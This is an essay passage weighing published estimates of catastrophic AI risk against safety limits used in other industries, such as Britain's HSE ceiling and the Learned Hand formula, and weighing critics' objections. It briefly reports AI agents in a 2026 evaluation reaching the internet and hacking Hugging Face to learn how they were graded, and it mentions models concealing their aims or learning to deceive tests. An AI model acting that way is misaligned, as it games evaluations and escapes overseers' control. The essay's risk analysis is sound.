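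This result is compatible with the 5% median, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of widespread AI misinformation at 95%, and reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked about priorities. The answers do show that extinction is not what most AI researchers spend their time worrying about, which is easy to forget after reading the statements from Anthropic.

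*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks over the next five years. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, and the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five of them.

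However, the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. Either more than a million deaths or $100 billion of financial damage would qualify, and Hurricane Katrina caused more financial damage than that. The figures are also hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' estimates don't imply an overall chance that high, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

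### Forecasters

Some of the lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and experts on various global risks. It asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the chance of this happening at 0.01% by 2030 and about 2% by 2100. The median expert put it at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100.

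By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check the participants' answers to 38 shorter-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate, so we can't use their records to decide which to believe about 2100. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

That mistake could matter a lot. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts a similar question about two possible futures, one in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high for the second future as for the first. If faster progress raises the risk this much, forecasters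 who expected slow progress in 2022 should have raised their estimates since.

In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was slightly lower, at 62%. Some of the forecasters doubted that such events would escalate to killing a tenth of humanity, because they expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose protections.

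| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 (mean) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% |
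| AI experts, 2026 (median), if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 (median), if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2100 | 0.01% / about 2% |

Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median expert, even when the expert assumes rapid progress. He gives a higher probability to everyone dying within ten years than the median expert gives to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. He may know something the panel does not, because he works with models before their release, but he also works among people who share his fears.

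All of these figures cover AI as a whole, so none of them gives the marginal risk from a single company.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare ways of estimating a probability. An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash by induction, from records of many similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike by deduction, from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases to count and no tested theory of how it would happen, so any estimate is a subjective judgment that looks more scientific than it is when written as a percentage.

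One experiment strongly supports them. When researchers asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. They gave other people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that this effect has turned up only once, and that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. The second point is a good one, but if a change of format can move the median by a factor of 750,000, many of the respondents cannot have had a definite probability in mind.

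Governments still have to guess how large the risk is, even if the estimates are poor. A government that leaves AI unregulated for that reason is acting as though the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for that. The estimates could also be too low. If the true figure behind an estimate of 5% could easily be 0.05%, it could also be 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about alien invasions, which are also hard to rule out, but AI differs because companies are actively building it.

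Narayanan and Kapoor are right on the narrower point. No one should write a law that applies if the risk of extinction is 5% but not if it is 3%, because no one can tell the two apart. But their objection is limited to public policy, so it does not excuse a company from taking its own staff's beliefs seriously. Their argument also does not show that the risk is small. At most, the surveys and statements show that many well-informed people, including some who build these systems, cannot rule out a risk of several percent. That is much less than knowing the risk is 10%, but it is a good reason to look for a better method.

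### Tracing the path from hazard to harm

Engineers in other fields break an accident into steps and estimate each one, rather than asking people for one overall guess. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to do the same. They define a risk model as a set of scenarios, which trace the causes that lead from a hazard to a harm, together with estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. Developers need the estimates to choose between precautions, and estimates made without scenarios are likely to leave things out.

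Take a person who wants to use an AI model to make a biological weapon. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the model's safeguards | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that the model's help then turns a failure into a working weapon | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that the weapon kills very many people | 2% | 10% | 50% |
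| **Catastrophes per year (all four multiplied)** | **1 in 6 million** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 16** |

In each step the high estimate is 25 times the low one, which is a reasonable amount of uncertainty. Over four steps, this multiplies to 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, so the highest overall estimate is about 400,000 times the lowest. Without making any arithmetic errors, a company that wanted to look safe could quote the lowest estimate and a campaigner could quote the highest.

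The extremes are unlikely, though, because an assessor would have to be wrong in the same direction four times. Assessors usually account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, values near the middle are most likely (technically, each step follows a lognormal distribution), and the errors are independent. Then 90% of the results fall between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 400, which is still a very wide range but much narrower than the one from multiplying the extremes.

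The mean of the simulated results is about 1 in 1,500, nearly seven times the middle figure of 1 in 10,000, because a small number of very bad results pull it up. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting competition, Bates discusses this effect in a longer chain of steps ending in catastrophe from out-of-control AI. His best estimate was about 1.6%, and he argued that means are misleading when the steps are this uncertain, since the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That fairly describes the world we probably live in, but a regulator who wants to know how many deaths to expect has to use the mean. In the weapons example, reporting only the middle figure would make the danger look much smaller than it is.

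Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. A person skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better than most at laboratory work. An assessor who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them, and in the worst case the range is again the full 1 in 6 million to 1 in 16. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such connections.

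The estimate is useful despite this uncertainty, mainly because the chain splits one question that nobody can answer into four that different people can partly answer. Intelligence agencies know something about how many people attempt such attacks. A developer can pay experts to try to defeat its safeguards, and can run trials to find out how much the model helps a novice. The chain also shows how much a precaution would reduce the risk. If better monitoring cut the chance of getting past the safeguards from 5% to 1%, the risk would fall to a fifth of what it was. In this example, the middle figure is 1 in 500 for the inherent risk, with no safeguards at all, and 1 in 10,000 for the residual risk, with safeguards in place.

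Loss of control is much harder to model. A company can test whether its safeguards stop a human attacker, but if the scenario involves an AI concealing its aims during testing, the company can't be sure of the test results. Developers also have no blueprint to check for faults. A risk model of one scenario leaves out all the other paths to harm, including those nobody has thought of, and Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed safety arguments applies to risk models too. For the gravest dangers, Touzet and colleagues therefore want AI systems with parts that engineers can prove safe, because the nuclear and aviation industries do not rely on probabilities alone. They think such systems need much more research.

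Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to model the most serious risks. But in late 2025 Touzet and colleagues found that public estimates, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, went little further than measuring what the models can do. A high score on a virology test would help with estimating the third step of the weapons example, but not how many people are trying or how often they get past the safeguards, so it is only one input to an estimate of residual risk. The figures from Amodei and Hubinger are no substitute, because they are personal judgments about AI in general, not estimates of the residual risk from any Anthropic model.

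## Setting the AI figures beside other fields' limits

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reported. We can use Hubinger's estimate to roughly check this claim.

### The risk to one person

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, while most safety limits are yearly. If the chance each year is p, and it stays the same, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 90% gives

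p = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%,

or about 1 in 95 a year. In most industries a person's own risk is much smaller than the risk of an accident, because most people are somewhere else at the time. Here everyone dies, so the two are equal. The British ceiling for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, and Hubinger's estimate is about 105 times that. It would roughly double the average person's chance of dying in any given year.

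The ten-year risk would have to be below about 0.1% to meet the ceiling, and below 0.001% to count as broadly acceptable. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the ceiling.

The risk probably varies from year to year. Hubinger thinks current models carry little risk and worries about their successors. If he is right, the risk is well below 1% now and will be well above it later, though the yearly average is still about 1%.

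Other people's estimates give very different results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so each person's risk could be anywhere from a tenth of that probability to the full probability.

| Estimate | Average chance per year | Each person's yearly risk | Multiple of the British ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% in 10 years | 1 in 95 | 1 in 95 | 105 |
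| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid: 5% by 2050 | 1 in 470 | 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 470 | 2 to 21 |
| AI researchers, 2023: 5% within 100 years | 1 in 1,950 | At most 1 in 1,950 | At most 5 |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow: 1% by 2050 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,400 | 0.4 to 4 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 3,900 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.01% by 2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 80,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

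Whether AI exceeds the limit therefore depends on whose estimate one accepts. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is well below it, but AI progressed faster than they expected in the several years after they made that forecast. A risk below this limit could still exceed HSE's separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

### Eight billion deaths at once

That limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the allowed probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 800 billion a year. Hubinger's estimate is more than 8 billion times higher, though this ratio proves very little.

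The answer depends almost entirely on the slope of the line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for a limit on the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people:

F ≤ C / N^α

Here C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. Extending HSE's point in proportion means setting α to 1. The Dutch line for chemical plants has an α of 2 and a C of 0.001. For 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million, which is 500 times as strict as the British one. For 8 billion deaths, it is 80 billion times as strict. Nobody drew either line with extinction in mind, so we should not use a disagreement about chemical plants to decide how strict a limit on extinction risk should be.

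Such lines can mislead even for ordinary accidents. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that they can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. For example, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 8,000 years fails the extended British test, which allows accidents that large at most once in 10,000 years. Yet it causes only 0.0125 deaths a year on average. A plant with many possible accidents, killing from one to 1,000 people, passes if it stays just under the line throughout, although it causes about 0.075 deaths a year, six times as many.

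Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize the average harm. By that measure, Hubinger's estimate amounts to about 84 million expected deaths a year, more than the number who now die each year from all causes. This figure is more useful than "8 billion times the limit" because it does not depend on anyone's choice of slope.

The British limit is also less firm than it looks. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, the agency does not force companies to reduce a risk that is purely societal, but asks them to take affordable precautions voluntarily. And no company could show that it met a limit of 1 in 800 billion because, as Ord and colleagues argued, the chance of a mistake in the safety case would be far larger.

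### The risk matrix

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote the MIRI essay makes the comparison with much rougher figures. A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side, in tenfold steps, and severity along the other. Engineers put each hazard in a square, and the square's color shows how urgent it is. At a well-run American refinery, managers tolerate an orange risk only until they can fix it, and they may shut down the whole plant over a red one. The largest risk they routinely accept from any one source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death.

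For AI, the engineer takes extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the 5% to 10% probability from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The resulting risk is far beyond the red corner of any refinery's risk matrix. The engineer argues that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt at once, and its most senior experts would work on the problem until their estimates were much lower.

The engineer warns against taking this comparison at face value. The survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project, and it is a risk over an unstated period, not a yearly risk. Spread over a century, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which moves AI two squares towards safety. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of aligned AI and the future lives that AI might improve or prevent.

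The engineer replies that a few squares do not matter when the outcome is everyone's death. This is a strength of the method, since the estimates are too vague for anything finer. But no regulator has ever colored in the squares for extinction, so the engineer had to do it by judgment, and a reader could judge differently.

### Is the comparison fair?

The AI estimates cover a whole industry, while most limits apply to one plant at a time. To set limits for single sites, Dutch advisers on flood defenses decide how much risk the country should tolerate from an activity and divide it among the sites. With about 1,000 sites, their formula gives the limit that Dutch planners use for a single chemical plant, so a limit for the whole industry would be 1,000 times looser. This adjustment matters much less for the risk to an individual, because few people live beside 1,000 chemical plants, whereas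 every AI developer endangers the same 8 billion people. If the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index contributed equally to Hubinger's figure, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 860 a year, still 12 times the British ceiling. If 106 companies shared the same total risk equally, each would meet the ceiling, but the total risk to the public would be unchanged.

Some companies may add very little risk. In the invented example, closing one company would lower the industry's risk from 10% to 9.5%. If the period is ten years, that company's marginal risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times the ceiling. But a small developer that only copies the leaders could well be under the ceiling.

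Marginal risk is a problematic measure because companies choose what to measure it against. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers compare a new model with their own previous one, and others with their competitors' models. Total risk can then grow unnoticed through a series of small increases. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, 25 releases will multiply the risk by almost 11. European transport regulators also use a relative test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could.

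A more damaging objection is that the AI figures are opinions. Aviation's 1-in-a-billion figure also rests on assumptions, but engineers have at least measured how often the parts fail. In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, two longtime analysts of nuclear and environmental risks distrust precise-looking figures for catastrophe and prefer to examine how one would happen. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

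For AI to meet the British ceiling, Hubinger's estimate would have to be about 100 times too high. An error that large is quite possible in an opinion about something that has never happened. NASA's managers were wrong by more than that about the Space Shuttle, which had already flown, although they underestimated the risk. So the comparison cannot establish whether AI meets the limit.

The limits also come from industries that have had a long time to improve. American regulators licensed reactors for decades before they adopted their final safety goals in 1986. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that steamboat, mining and early aviation companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the cost. It may therefore seem unreasonable to expect AI to be as safe at the start as aviation is now.

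But those industries improved by learning from accidents that most people survived. They also had failures they could see. The MIRI essay distinguishes an evident failure, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from a hidden one, such as a flat spare in the trunk. If a developer trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may simply get better at deceiving, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. Besides, regulators are often stricter with new projects than with old ones, since it is cheaper to change a plan than to rebuild a plant. Near Dutch chemical sites, the limit for small offices is 1 in 100,000 a year if they already exist and 1 in a million if they are new. (A new office is not a new technology, but the reasoning is similar.)

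Then there are the benefits. HSE tolerates risks in its middle range because people get things like jobs, electricity and cheaper goods in return. Its limits therefore already assume that an activity is useful, and a company can't count ordinary benefits a second time. The Dutch flood advisers put rough figures on how much choice and benefit should matter:

| Activity | Acceptable yearly risk of death | Chosen? | Benefit to the person |
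|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 1 in 100 | Yes | Direct |
| Driving a car | 1 in 10,000 | Partly | Direct |
| Living where it might flood | 1 in 100,000 | No | Some |
| Living near a factory | 1 in 1 million | No | None |

Hubinger's estimate puts everyone on Earth at about a mountaineer's level of risk, though very few people chose to take it. AI's supporters expect much more than ordinary benefits, but even if AI abolished every other cause of death, it would not save enough lives in a year to offset a 1% chance of killing everyone in that year. Benefits that lasted long after the dangerous decade could justify more risk, but the British ceiling does not account for them.

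Finally, limits can be too strict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, cite air traffic control as an example of how to treat a serious danger. But they concede in a footnote to *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that flying may be safer than is best for society. Laxer rules would make tickets cheaper, and more people would fly instead of driving, which is more dangerous. Critics of nuclear regulation likewise argue that it kept coal plants running, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

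These are good arguments for loosening some very tight limits. But if Britain raised its ceiling tenfold, Hubinger's estimate would still be ten times too high. Governments can also relax a rule that proves too strict, as they did with recombinant DNA experiments. Caution also does irreversible harm, because some people would die waiting for treatments that AI would have discovered, but humanity would still be there to correct the mistake.

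### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison looks at the wrong thing. They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it. A 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the central reason: benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it.

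If so, the hospital, airline or bank that uses a model is the equivalent of the chemical plant, and the limits of its own industry should apply. For example, an AI system that helps to fly an aircraft has to meet aviation's existing standards. When discussing accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not reactors, partly because a country that is careless with reactors mainly harms itself. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its license. Their example of what can go wrong is social media, whose harms are hard to trace to any one product, so neither customers nor regulators did much about them.

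Users and governments would take most of the precautions that follow. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should screen their orders, and hospitals and power companies should fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. An AI system should have access only to what it needs for its task, and should stop automatically if it exceeds set limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to report harmful incidents and governments to protect whistleblowers.

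In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* against licenses for powerful models and bans on open-weight ones. They said these measures would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, while giving governments lasting power over what people may build and publish. They do not rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated and the burden falls on people who did not cause it. The American government once restricted encryption because criminals might use it, and encryption later made online banking possible.

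Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's precautions are sensible whatever one thinks about extinction. But they say they are describing the median outcome, and safety limits exist for much less likely outcomes. Someone could be 99% sure that AI will remain a normal technology for the next ten years. If the other 1% meant extinction, the risk would still be ten times the British ceiling.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. This is a fair description of the uncertainty, but observing an asteroid does not bring it closer, whereas AI developers keep building more capable systems while the research goes on.

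Much depends on whether people will discover that an AI system is dangerous before it can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, because organizations test new systems on unimportant tasks first. For example, a robot that stole paperclips from a shop would not get a more responsible job. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it is a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

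There is also some evidence that testing itself can be dangerous. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss this case in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* and seek a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and better computer security can help prevent this kind of attack. But it happened while a developer was testing its agents, before any customer could have tried them on something unimportant, so a developer's own operations can sometimes be hazardous, as a chemical plant's are.

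### What is left of the comparison

These comparisons do not show that AI is 100 times too dangerous. The figure of 100 comes from one researcher's opinion, and some forecasters' estimates would meet the British ceiling. The limit of 1 in 800 billion is not worth using to criticize anyone. A risk estimate for the whole industry also does not show that any particular company, especially a small one, is over the limit.

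The objections do much less to show that AI is within the limit. If a regulator accepted Hubinger's estimate, divided it among nine companies and loosened the ceiling tenfold, each company would still be slightly over. To get comfortably below the ceiling, one has to believe that the estimate is much too high, the company adds very little to the total, or the benefits justify an exception no ordinary industry gets.

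Any of these might be true, but in other dangerous fields the company would have to show it. Behrens and Özcan contrast this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves. HSE expects a company to rely on the best scientific advice available, even when the evidence is thin. For AI, that advice includes many estimates of several percent. Developers would need to publish good reasons to think the true figure is below 0.1% over ten years. In December 2025 the MIRI engineer knew of no major AI company that had published any concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

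## Judging conduct without predicting catastrophe

Someone who cannot tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% or 0.01% cannot say whether developers exceed the British ceiling, but can still judge how much care they take. We judge drivers this way. Most people who drive home drunk arrive safely, yet the police can arrest a drunk driver without showing that a crash was likely. A sober driver whose new tire bursts may kill a pedestrian without being at fault.

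Applied to AI developers, the argument runs like this:

1. Whether people act responsibly depends on what they knew, or should have found out, and on the care they took. It does not depend on whether harm followed or was more likely than not.
2. Anyone who knows that an activity could kill other people owes them each precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.
3. Some frontier AI developers believe, or have good reason to believe, that their work could kill a very large number of people.
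4. Those developers have left out precautions that cost less than the harm they could be expected to prevent.
5. Those developers are therefore acting irresponsibly, even if a catastrophe is unlikely and even if none ever happens.

There has to be some chance of catastrophe, since nobody owes precautions against the impossible, but it can be small.

There is plenty of evidence about what developers believe. Anthropic disclosed the danger in its own prospectus. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Mistral's leaders dismiss the danger, but that doesn't excuse them if they should have looked harder, just as feeling sober doesn't excuse a drunk driver.

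The claim that developers leave out worthwhile precautions is much easier to dispute, and a critic has to prove it practice by practice. Even Coxon only partly supports it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told Wired that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners on safety. He fears that competition will eventually push even a careful company into taking greater risks, which is a serious worry but different from accusing Anthropic of leaving out precautions now.

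### The sunken barge

American courts have a formula for deciding when someone has a duty to take a precaution, and it comes from a case about a barge full of flour. On January 4, 1944, men from a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the ropes on a row of six barges while trying to reach another barge. The row broke loose. One of the six, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat if anyone had known it was leaking. But the man responsible for the barge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

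In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

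Hand never put numbers into the formula or asked whether the barge was more likely than not to break loose. He also kept the ruling narrow, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and leaving open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. But he expected the owner to allow for other people's mistakes. The harbor was crowded, the January days were short and wartime crews were in a hurry, so somebody was bound to be careless with the ropes eventually. By the same reasoning, a developer that expects criminals to steal or misuse its model owes the public more precautions.

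Hand doubted that the tug's men would have listened to the caretaker, so the caretaker probably could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help. Much of what people ask of AI developers is similar, such as monitoring their agents and being able to stop them.

As written, the formula assumes that a precaution would prevent the whole loss. Most precautions only make the loss less likely, so it is fairer to compare the burden with the loss multiplied by the *reduction* in its probability. A court can make this comparison after the barge has sunk, but no one could sue after human extinction, so someone has to make it in advance.

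### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the probability of extinction by a tenth, for example from 10% to 9%. That is only about an eighth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic's share offering raised in November, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026). With 8 billion people alive, a cut of one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, at $125 each. The next table repeats the calculation for lower probabilities, and then for a precaution with only a 1 in 100 chance of working.

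| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Cost per life if the precaution has a 1 in 100 chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | $125 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 8 million | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |

Every figure in the third column is far below HSE's value of £1 million for preventing a death, which was roughly $1.4 million in 2001. The precaution would break even at a probability of extinction of about 1 in 110,000. Hubinger and the typical superforecaster disagree enormously about the risk, but on these assumptions they should both want to buy it. (If the catastrophe had a probability of 0.01% and killed only a tenth of humanity, the cost would be $1.25 million per life, which is still just below HSE's figure.)

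The table covers the whole industry, but one company can reduce only its own share of the risk. A company that added half a percentage point to the total risk could cut its contribution by a tenth for $2,500 per expected life saved, which is still very cheap.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the precaution works. No one has shown that any precaution cuts the probability of extinction by a tenth, and such a cut would be hard to measure. If the precaution has only a 1 in 100 chance of working, the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 1,100, and someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% should refuse to pay for it. A precaution could even make things worse, for example by slowing a careful company and letting a careless one take the lead. Besides costing money, a long delay would also postpone the benefits of AI.

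So critics will usually do better to propose precautions that engineers can test on a smaller scale. For example, engineers can test whether a barrier keeps agents off the internet, or whether a company can shut down a thousand agents within a minute. Passing such a test would not prove that the precaution would work against a far more capable system, but it is better evidence than a promise to be careful.

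### Risking everything

Sometimes the obvious precaution is not to take the risk at all. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. At HSE's value for a life, the expected loss is £40,000, too much to pay to save five minutes.

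Häggström compares the driver with Altman deciding whether to release a new model. He notes that no one knows the probability of an AI disaster, that the benefits of a model are much greater than five minutes saved, that the possible loss is greater still, and that the driver asked his passengers first. He thinks that on balance these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint. The greater benefits surely count against restraint, though, and working out by how much would require the probabilities that no one knows. But Häggström reasonably puts the burden of proof on the developers, who should show before release that the risk is small.

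The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his, but warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of destroying the world, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

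A common objection is that such arguments can justify anything. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward was reason enough to believe in God, and by similar reasoning a tiny chance of a vast loss would justify any precaution. Häggström takes this objection seriously. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he is unwilling to call such a risk forbidden because of that calculation alone.

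The objection is much stronger against versions of the argument that also count future generations, as some philosophers do. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and the probability of extinction is one in a billion, the $10 billion precaution saves 0.8 lives on average, at $12.5 billion each, and nobody should buy it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. If we count them, the same precaution at the same odds costs $10,000 per life, and the argument would justify spending almost any amount on almost any scare. Häggström is sympathetic to counting future people but now thinks this is an impractical detour, since the deaths of everyone now alive are bad enough.

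A 1 in 1,000 chance is also hard to call tiny when Britain's limit on risk to the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. The argument becomes weak only when the probability is so low that nobody can tell whether a precaution would raise or lower it.

### Critics who do not expect extinction

Some of the harshest critics of AI developers doubt the extinction scenarios. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power. Their 2025 paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, calls existential risks from AI speculative. They object that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons while discarding the safety limits that nuclear engineers worked out during the Cold War.

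Chauncey Starr, one of those engineers, proposed an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on each person's risk of death from nuclear power, the same figure as the later British ceiling. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and let others decide how much to accept. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable. Their paper is mainly about military uses, but the complaint applies to civilian models too. More tests for dangerous abilities would not satisfy them, because they think engineers can establish a system's safety only for a particular use.

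Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is even more dismissive of extinction risk. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that no one has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine. But he called the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face "reckless" and negligent. He compared them to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on like this, and thinks ordinary research precautions would prevent it. His confidence about superintelligence looks risky after a year of such rapid progress, but if he is wrong, the tests were even more reckless than he thinks.

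The psychologist Steven Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In the same letter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), he admitted that he had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release their products. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance of extinction at about 20% and wants an international agreement to slow AI down. The two disagree about almost everything to do with superintelligence, but neither thinks the companies should supervise themselves.

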